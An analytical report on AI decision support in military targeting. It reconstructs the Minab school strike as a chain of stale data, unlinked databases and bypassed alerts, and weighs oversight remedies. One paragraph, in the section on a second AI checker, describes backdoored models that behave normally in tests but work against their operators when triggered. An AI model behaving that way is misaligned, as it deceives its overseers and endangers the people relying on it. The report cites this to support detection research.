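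Speed also affects judgments about a series of strikes as a whole. Commanders assess proportionality attack by attack, so 100 strikes that each kill four civilians could all be judged proportionate while killing 400 civilians in total. Political leaders have time to see the total and change the rules if those strikes take a year, but if they take a day, the leaders learn the total too late to change it.

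### The September 2026 hearing

Congress took up these questions at a hearing on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none representing the armed forces. Witnesses told members that human approval may not ensure human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

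Two of the witnesses came from organisations that had already asked for much stricter limits. In June, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asked companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the targeting cycle altogether. Either measure would prevent one-minute reviews of machine-generated targets, but it would also stop a headquarters from using the software to give its officers 55 minutes for each decision instead of ten.

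The military had stated its position before the hearing. Cooper said in March that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In May, Stanley testified about tools that "amplify human judgment". The Pentagon has also said it does not want to eliminate human oversight of attacks, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

These statements address the fear that machines will decide for themselves, but the witnesses were worried that a person can approve a strike without judging it. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, comes closer to addressing that concern. He told Task & Purpose that AI may support the targeting cycle but must not control it, and that the standard is whether commanders keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". An officer who approves whatever appears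 on the screen would fail that standard, even though a human made the final decision.

Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the question. Tests of the models can't supply it because, as Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues, they reveal little about how people use AI under stress and time pressure in a hierarchy. Records from real headquarters would be more useful, especially records of how long officers spend on each target and what share of recommendations they reject. If 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong, as reported for Lavender, and officers reject only 1%, they catch at most a tenth of its errors, however long they spend on each recommendation.

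## Where the decision process failed in the Minab school strike

The Pentagon has not published records of how its officers reviewed targets in Iran, but journalists have reconstructed much of the history of one target, the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. American missiles destroyed the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American intelligence still listed it as a military building. Some observers blame AI for the strike, while others think better use of AI would have prevented it.

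### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building used to belong to the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that a play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

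In 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

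Every target in the database has an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for this target was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, the headquarters that runs the war. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which focused on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

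The platform staff use to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Officers at Central Command then set the coordinates using DIA data that labelled the school a military target.

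Legal advisers review American targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them. Nobody has said publicly who approved this one.

The school was hit on Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes the morning from about 9:40, when bombs began falling on Tehran. Teachers telephoned parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father collected his son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, but a teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school.

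### The number of dead

Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission gives the same figures, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced 156 deaths, including 120 pupils and a six-month-old fetus, replacing an earlier official figure of 168.

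Higher death tolls are still cited. UN News (2026) reported that the UN mission's chair spoke in March of more than 168 dead, and Iranian state media gave at least 175. Members of Congress repeated the 175 figure in an October letter published by Rep. Crow's office (2026). The explosions left many bodies unrecognisable, so the early counts were bound to be uncertain. The list of names is the firmest evidence, and Airwars treats 157 as a minimum.

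### What is confirmed and what is not

The public evidence that the missiles were American is strong. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. At a briefing on 4 March, the Pentagon showed a map of its strikes with a mark at Minab's location. The UN mission also attributed the strike to the United States. The US government has never accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us."

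Much less is public about the decision itself:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The building had become a school, separate from the base | Satellite images and the school's website |
| An American missile hit it | Video, weapons experts, the UN mission and unnamed US officials |
| DIA data labelled it a military target | People briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings |
| An analyst had identified it as a school around 2019 | One unnamed US official, and the Los Angeles Times |
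| Commanders passed over warnings about old data | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| Maven recommended the site | Unnamed people involved in the internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg |

The Pentagon's inquiry could confirm or correct most of this. Lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a report in April and that Central Command has held it since. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

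Secrecy may also have kept other officers from learning from the strike. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although this information could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review.

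### Competing explanations

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) presents the case against blaming the software. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said the base was a fixed target, the kind analysts select in advance from a list the United States has built over decades. AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. People failed to notice the changes in the images or to record them where it mattered. Officials who spoke to the Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

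The dates support part of this explanation. The fence was up by 2016 and Project Maven began in 2017, so the label was wrong before the software existed. AI therefore didn't create the error, but it may have contributed to the failure to catch it in 2026. Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school, but the American military had AI and it didn't prevent the strike.

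In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets and considers it beside the point whether AI was involved. Starting in 2022, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, partly because experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the incidents in Afghanistan. The Pentagon eliminated these positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The October letter from Congress says that Central Command's civilian-harm staff reportedly fell from more than ten to one.

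The cuts removed people who might have caught the error, and Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike. But a full team might also have missed it, since the false label had survived the years when the programme was running. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre from 2024, told AP that staff already knew the list of protected sites was out of date. The cuts then stopped the centre's work on updating it.

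The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated data in this strike showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The reported warnings are relevant to that finding because Human Rights Watch counts recklessness as criminal intent, and ignoring a warning is harder to excuse than never receiving one.

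Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026 gives AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the inquiry's findings as a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts and now took minutes.

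These explanations are largely compatible because they concern different stages of the same failure. People and badly connected systems left the wrong label in place for a decade, and haste and misplaced trust could explain why nobody questioned it in February. Bloomberg's sources do contradict the officials who in March thought new technology was an unlikely cause. The sources spoke after the inquiry had done much of its work, which is a reason to give their account more weight. But both groups are anonymous, and officials may have an interest in blaming either the software or the people who used it.

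### Whether Maven recommended the school

According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day. The Post reported in March that Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, but the Post did not establish that the school was one of them. A former senior defence official warned the Post against concluding that Maven was involved, saying he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

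Both accounts can be true, because "recommending" a target can mean finding a new one or picking an old one from a list. If Maven took the site from the existing database and ranked it for the first day, the former official is right about where the target came from and Bloomberg's sources are right about what the software did.

The difference affects how much an officer should have trusted the recommendation. Suppose 2% of old entries describe buildings that have since become civilian. If Maven ranks entries by military importance and takes each building's function from the same database, the chance that a recommended entry is wrong is still about 2%. The recommendation adds no independent evidence about what the building is, so an officer who took it as confirmation would have counted the same record twice.

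David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, though nobody has reported otherwise, and it does not establish how much that person relied on the software.

### Which limit was binding

In the earlier example of a targeting cell, the slowest step set the output, so only one limit was binding at a time. But one successful check is enough to catch an error. Several limits may therefore have been binding on 28 February, meaning that easing any one of them could have saved the school.

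The officers who approved the strike lacked a crucial piece of information that their own government already had, so collecting more would have added little. If The Decoder is right that the images used for targeting were seven years old, even those were good enough, because images from 2019 should already have shown the fence and the play area.

A lack of computing ability is the weakest explanation for the failure. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a site's entry with recent images and public listings, checking 1,000 first-day targets would take 500 hours, or about a week's work for 13 analysts. The half hour is an assumption, but the Israeli military says the United States and Israel spent "thousands of hours" building their target lists.

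There is better evidence that attention was scarce. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Yet analysts had looked at this building more than once, and one had understood what it was. The lapse in attention was mainly at the last stage, when staff could have followed up on the alerts.

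How serious that failure was depends on how many targets carried a warning about old data, and nobody has published that number. If 50 of 1,000 first-day targets carried one, half-hour checks on all 50 would have taken 25 hours, and skipping them would be hard to defend. If 800 did, the checks would have taken 400 hours, and the warnings would have been little help to staff in choosing which targets to check first.

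Time was short partly because the United States chose when to start the war. Commanders could argue that delay would have given Iran a chance to move ships and missiles and to hide its leaders. This is a good reason not to postpone the whole attack, but a poor reason to strike every building on the first day. Leaving one building with an unverified entry off the list until someone had checked it would have weakened the attack very little.

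The evidence is strongest for organisation as a binding limit. One part of the intelligence system knew about the school and another chose the target. Investigators had to examine the DIA, Central Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to learn who should have verified the data. Several agencies are more likely to catch a mistake if their checks are independent. Three independent checks that each miss one error in five would together miss only 0.8% of errors. But if an officer, a lawyer and a computer program all rely on the same database entry, they can all miss an error in it.

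### Three ways it might have gone differently

A slower process without AI would have left more time for checking, but nobody had corrected the wrong label during the roughly ten years when there was no time pressure. The United States also made a very similar mistake in 1999, before it had such software, when the CIA used outdated maps and identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and they ordered the strike, which killed three people.

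A slower staff would also have produced fewer targets, which might have spared a minor site. But the Guard's navy was a top target, so the base would probably have been on a shorter list too. A delay of a few hours could still have saved many lives, because families were already collecting their children and a strike that evening would probably have hit a nearly empty building. That would have been luck, since the label would still have been wrong.

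Software that compares satellite images over time is a more promising remedy, and the military already had some. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a computer comparison if they notice an anomaly. Nobody has established whether they did so in this case. The procedure is weak because the software examines only sites that a person already finds suspicious.

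Running the comparison on every target would remove that weakness. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets have changed use, and the software flags 95% of them along with 10% of the others. At half an hour each, analysts could check the 117 flagged targets in about 59 hours, instead of 500 hours for the full list, and would find 19 of the 20. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how AI could extend the capacity to verify targets as well as to produce them.

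The comparison would need the right starting image. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) found that between September 2024 and December 2025 the school's grounds and walls appeared to have been freshly painted, while the base gained new gates and two probable guard positions. Software that compared only those two dates would have reported an active and growing military site. To find the fence, it would have needed the images analysts used for the original label. An analyst would then have needed to recognize that a new wall and a sports field meant a school and not, for instance, a barracks.

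Older accuracy figures for Maven are little help in judging this option. Air Force Times reports that Maven's rate of correct identifications fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, but recognising a vehicle in a single image is a different task from noticing that a building has a new wall.

Some targeting experts also suggest an automatic check against services such as Google Maps. The school had a website, so such a check might have worked in Minab. But if an army removed every target listed online as a school, an enemy could protect a base by listing it as one. It is therefore safer for the check to prompt a person to review the target than to remove it automatically.

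Linking the databases would address the reported failure most directly. The analyst's finding would have reached the people who developed targets, and military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if those people had known it was a school. Detecting the changes did no good without a link if, as a source quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) said, a surveillance tool had picked them up but its findings never reached the database.

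Linking the systems would have required no advance in AI, and it would probably have prevented the strike, provided that the note appeared beside the target's name and not in a separate queue. Commanders reportedly passed over the alerts they did have, so even a linked note could have gone unread among other warnings. But a note that identifies a building as a school is much harder to dismiss than an alert that the building's entry is old.

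### How much one strike can prove

Commentators can use the same disaster to support opposite conclusions, as they have with the Vincennes. Crootof calls automation bias a primary cause, because the ship's Aegis system marked the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the incident as a case of a crew distrusting a correct identification by Aegis. These accounts differ on what Aegis showed the crew, even after official investigations and almost four decades, and the Minab findings are not yet public.

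We also can't estimate an error rate from Minab, because people know about it only because the process failed, and nobody outside the military knows how many wrong entries staff or software caught before the first day. Striking more targets can make a disaster more likely even if each target is reviewed as well as before. If, for example, one target in 5,000 is a school with an outdated label that nobody catches, a first day with 100 targets has a 2% chance of including at least one such school, and a first day with 1,000 targets has an 18% chance.

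The Minab case gives least support to the view that war itself sets the limits on rational decisions. Whether a building is a school has a definite answer, and there is no sign that Iran disguised this one. Most of the confusion came from the Americans' own files. Shanahan may still be right, as he told the Post, that anyone who thinks AI will "magically solve the fog and friction of war" is lying.

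The military's system reportedly put the school on a list of recommended targets. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, also finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate. Supporters of AI can point out that the military could have had software that searched the files and images with little effort. But Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

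The view that the limit moves to the people who interpret outputs fits Minab best. Producing target lists became much faster, but verifying them still depended on scarce analysts and a database from the 1980s. Lewis warned that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. But the Belgrade strike showed that verification was already failing before Maven, so the limit may have been there all along. To show that AI moved it, the inquiry would have to find that Central Command verified a smaller share of old entries in 2026 than when staff built the lists by hand.

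## Whether design and training can ease the new limits

If interpreting outputs is now the limit in many headquarters, better design and training might ease it. A remedy can make each check faster or better at finding errors, or it can reduce the number of outputs that need a check. Small improvements could matter a great deal. In the DASH-2 calculation, cutting the check from two minutes to one doubled the number of checked plans. But much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, and most of the military proposals are untested.

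### Recommending an answer or organising the evidence

Software can recommend an answer or only organise the evidence. The second approach should reduce automation bias, because the user has no recommendation to copy. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in emergency medicine, where people also decide quickly on incomplete reports.

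Researchers asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians whether injured children needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. The 12 cases came from real patients, and the researchers deliberately chose close calls. Participants listened to a spoken report, which lasted 91 seconds on average, then had 30 more seconds to finish answering. In three cases they had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings during the report and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display also recommended for or against each treatment after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. Participants knew that it could make mistakes, but not how often.

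The analysis covers 816 decisions:

| | No AI | Information only | Information and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the final answer came during the report | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Correct, when the final answer came after the report | 55% | 65% | 68% |
| Odds of a correct decision, compared with no AI | – | 1.26 times | 1.80 times |

Information with recommendations was better than no support, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Information alone brought no clear improvement. The direct comparison between the two displays was inconclusive, so the experiment does not show that information with recommendations is better than information alone.

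It is also unclear how much the recommendations contributed. The two displays were identical until the report ended, yet answers given before then were right 64% of the time in one condition and 55% in the other. Part of this gap arose because, in 16 decisions, participants corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation, which moved those decisions into the later group. Counting them as errors in the earlier group would lower the 64% only to about 61%, so chance may account for some of the remaining gap.

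The recommendations corrected some mistakes. In 66 decisions, a clinician had chosen a wrong answer before a correct recommendation appeared, and 15 of these answers (23%) changed to the right one. In 31 decisions, a clinician had chosen the right answer before a wrong recommendation appeared, and two of these (6%) changed to the wrong one. The clinicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they were cautious about changing their answers. Copying every recommendation would have scored 75%, about ten points more than they achieved.

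Neither display slowed decisions, although the time limit left little room for delay. In a third of the decisions with recommendations, participants had moved on before the advice appeared. Earlier advice would reach more people in time, but the software would have less information to base it on.

The results apply best to military decisions such as whether a radar track is a threat, where a trained crew has a minute or two and a definite answer exists. Even there, an enemy may fake the evidence, which did not happen in the experiment. The clinicians also heard the findings that the display summarised, so they could notice if it left something out, whereas an officer with a ranked list of targets has often not seen the underlying images. The results apply even less well to campaign plans, because nobody can judge a plan right or wrong beforehand.

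Participants worried less about the information display than about the recommendations, and one called the display "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that a summary can also mislead by stressing the wrong facts or omitting facts that nobody has collected. They suggest showing what is missing. A military display could similarly state that nobody had examined a building since 2013. They also suggest telling users how likely another piece of information is to change the recommendation and how long it would take to get. An officer could use both to judge whether a check was worth the time.

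### Explanations and prompts to check

Designers often add explanations so that users can see when a recommendation rests on a mistake. In the research that Mastrianni and colleagues review, explanations reduced reliance on wrong recommendations in some studies and increased it in others. They can also make medical staff more confident in a system even when the staff consider the explanation poor.

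Whether explanations help may depend on their type. One type lists the features that counted most, such as a vehicle's length and number of axles. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result, for example that the software would have labelled the vehicle a lorry if it had been two metres shorter. An officer who knows that local fuel tankers are unusually long could then suspect an error. Explanations may also work better when a task is difficult or the reward for getting it right is high, because they are then worth the effort of reading. That is encouraging for targeting, but reading explanations for 100 targets at 15 seconds each would take 25 minutes.

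Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see the machine's answer. The system may delay its recommendation or require the user to enter a provisional answer first. Mastrianni and colleagues report that this can make users less likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 recommendations are right, and a staff accepts 90% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. It acts on 90 wrong recommendations and rejects 90 right ones. If a prompt cuts acceptance to 70% for both, the staff acts on 70 wrong recommendations and rejects 270 right ones. The prompt prevents 20 bad decisions but also 180 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong recommendation is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of an air strike, but probably not of a supply delivery.

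Prompts also take time. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, having to answer first made hurried people less likely to match the AI's poor advice, but slowed them so much that they earned almost a quarter fewer points per minute. Users also tend to find systems with such prompts less useful. Ophthalmologists in one study disliked extra steps such as having to justify certain decisions.

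Prompts and explanations may have a longer-term benefit if they help people keep their skills. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment on nutrition choices in which people learned more when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation. Those who received a recommendation after making their own choice learned nothing extra. An army worried about losing expertise might therefore train with AI that gives only explanations, even if recommendations produce better decisions in combat.

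### How well a system fits its surroundings

Explanations and prompts affect how one person handles one output. Pfaff wants armed forces to assess the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures by how well it fits its operating environment. He proposes 13 metrics, grouped under three kinds of fit.

Representational fit concerns how accurately and usefully the system portrays the battlefield. One of its metrics is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of real targets that the software finds). A perfect system scores 1. The launcher software in the earlier example finds 95% of launchers, and 32% of its alerts are right when 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers. Its score is then

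F1 = 2 × 0.32 × 0.95 / (0.32 + 0.95) = 0.48.

The score rises to 0.89 with 1,000 launchers among the vehicles and falls to 0.09 with ten. The software is the same in each case, so the score measures how well the software suits a place, which is what Pfaff wants.

Inferential fit concerns how well people and software form and test explanations. In Pfaff's example of vehicles scattered across a valley, the enemy may be hiding them from sensors, using them to guard air defences, or spacing them out for no particular reason. The staff would score each explanation on how well it accounts for the evidence and whether it contradicts any. An explanation that fits everything seen in the valley could still score badly if it conflicted with wider knowledge, such as a report that the enemy has no air defences left in the region.

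Adaptive fit concerns whether decisions improve with feedback. Suppose a staff destroys a bridge to stop the enemy for a week, but the enemy repairs it in two days. A well-adapted system would assume two-day repairs in its next plan. Pfaff wants staffs to rescore the metrics every cycle and follow the trend, since a run of successes can hide a growing problem. His example is the prehistoric Natufians, who hunted only male gazelles and chose the largest. The smaller males left to breed fathered smaller offspring, until the herd no longer provided enough food.

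Pfaff doesn't say what score is good enough, and he reports no trial of the metrics. At five minutes per metric, a full review would also take over an hour, which is practical for a daily planning cycle but not for a target that will move in ten minutes. Software could calculate some scores, but people would still have to judge others, such as how well the output helps them understand the situation.

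Pfaff's related goal of "cognitive resonance" has a more serious problem. He takes the term from Putnoki and Orosz, who define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. A system that always agreed with its commander would score perfectly, but in the trauma experiment, the recommendations that changed a wrong answer were ones that contradicted the clinician. Pfaff also wants soldiers to question outputs and systems to highlight anomalies, so high resonance should count in a system's favour only if it also exposes mistakes well.

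### Limiting use and qualifying users

Commanders can also avoid many difficult interpretations by restricting where they use a system. CSET recommends that they authorise decision support for a set time, place and context, and prepare their forces to adjust its settings when conditions or their tolerance for risk change. The share of the launcher software's alerts that were right ranged from 5% where launchers were rare to 84% where they were common, so officers would have far fewer false alerts to reject if a commander allowed it only near a missile base and not on a motorway.

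This remedy adds no time to each decision, but it reduces coverage. Someone would have to search the motorway by slower methods, and an enemy who learned of the restriction could move launchers there. The commander also needs to know in advance where the system works well, so the restriction depends on testing.

CSET also wants operators to train on a system's limits, and those involved in lethal operations to pass an examination. It wants units to be certified regularly and a designated officer to record errors by both software and users. Amoroso and colleagues add that training should teach people to question the system as well as operate it, and should correct inflated ideas about AI from marketing. They also warn of selective adherence, in which people accept advice only when it confirms what they already believe. Making officers more sceptical in general would not cure that, since they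 might doubt only the advice they disliked.

There is little evidence that training works. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but that comparison could not isolate the effect of their education. A stronger test would randomly assign officers to different courses and measure how often they accepted right and wrong recommendations. Training happens before a battle, so it doesn't slow decisions during one, but it does take time. A one-day course for each of Maven's more than 100,000 users would take over 100,000 working days in total, and users would need refreshers as the software changed.

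### A second AI as the checker

Software can check outputs much faster than people can, so a headquarters might use a second AI system to review the first. Suppose the first system makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. The second system catches 90% of errors whose causes don't also affect it, wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, and sends everything it rejects to a person. But some of the 20 errors may come from an out-of-date record that both systems read, and the second system catches none of those.

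| Errors due to the shared record | Errors caught | Errors missed | Outputs sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 18 | 2 | 67 |
| 10 of 20 | 9 | 11 | 58 |
| 20 of 20 | 0 | 20 | 49 |

If the checker shares no errors with the first system, people review 67 outputs instead of 1,000, and only two errors get through, assuming the reviewers recognise the errors sent to them. At two minutes each, the reviews take a little over two hours instead of 33, which would ease the limit on human attention that the first system created.

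If all the errors come from the shared record, people spend more than an hour and a half reviewing 49 correct outputs and find no errors. The check may also create false confidence, because an officer who believed the two systems were independent would think an approved output had about a 0.2% chance of being wrong, when the true chance is 2.1%. In Minab, a checker that consulted only the official target database would have confirmed that the school was a military building.

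The checker therefore needs different evidence as well as a different model. A headquarters can test how independent the two systems are by running both on the same set of cases with known answers. If each system is wrong on 10% of the cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 6%, they share a weakness. The test cases have to include out-of-date records, new decoys and bad weather, or the shared weakness may not show up until the systems are in use.

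Deliberate tampering is harder to test for. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe models that someone has altered to behave normally in tests but work against their operators when a particular trigger appears. They cite research in which such behaviour survived standard safety measures. Two systems built on the same altered model could fail together even if they read different data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways support research into detecting such faults automatically, along with tests in realistic simulations.

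### Rules for human control

Institutions can require some of these remedies. Amoroso and colleagues want to extend "meaningful human control", a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons, to decision support. They would implement it through interfaces designed around human limits, a clear division of responsibility and better training. People would have to be able to judge whether the system has read its data correctly, weigh its recommendations carefully, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and reject bad advice.

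The standard does not specify how much time or accuracy is enough. Militaries could make it measurable by planting known errors among the recommendations during exercises. Officers' review would be a real safeguard if they caught 45 of 50 errors, but little more than a formality if they caught five, regardless of what the procedure required.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive therefore covers a missile that chooses its own target, but according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, it does not cover software that recommends a target for a person to approve. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software. The Pentagon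 would then have to name one person accountable for each engagement, keep readable records of the system's reasoning, and have people carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle.

At about 320 targets a day, the average in Iran after the first day, five such reviews of each target at ten minutes apiece would take 267 hours a day, or 34 officers working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could probably manage that, but making the five reviews independent would be harder.

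In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon had 90 days (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*), until early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, discussed disagreements over what counts as an autonomous weapon. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so it is uncertain whether the new version will cover decision support.

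Some members of Congress want the Pentagon's rules to cover AI decision support as well as weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons. A Senate committee's draft defence bill, which Liang describes, covers both military AI and autonomous weapons. It would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, create a central register of failures and near misses, and call for a study of how AI affects essential military skills. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The Senate text may not become law, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

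### Whether safeguards use up the time saved

Many of these remedies take time, and saving time is a main reason for using the software. The targeting team described earlier used software to cut the time for each decision from 60 minutes to 15. If the team added a 45-minute check to every decision, it would be back to 60 minutes per decision and ten decisions a day.

One answer is that the time is worthwhile. The model of human oversight in INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* allows some delay in exchange for more accurate judgment. The team in the example might make better decisions than before, even if it didn't make more of them. But this won't satisfy a commander who bought the software for its speed.

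Amoroso and colleagues offer a better option, which is to slow down only high-stakes decisions. If one decision in five needs the 45-minute check, the average time per decision rises from 15 minutes to 24. The team can then make 25 decisions a day, compared with ten before the software and 40 with no checks. It keeps half of its increase in output and still checks the most dangerous cases.

The method of choosing those cases can fail in the same way as the targeting system. If software had sorted targets by expected civilian harm and taken each building's function from the official database, it would probably have treated the Minab school as routine. Safer criteria don't assume the record is right. A headquarters could require a check on any building that nobody has independently examined in the past five years, or any site with homes nearby.

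Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have wrong labels, and 16 of these are among the 200 with the oldest entries. If each check takes half an hour, checking those 200 would take 100 hours and could find 16 errors. Checking 200 targets at random would take just as long and find about four.

Selective checking helps much less with nuclear warnings. Every alarm is high-stakes, so staff can't save time by leaving some unchecked.
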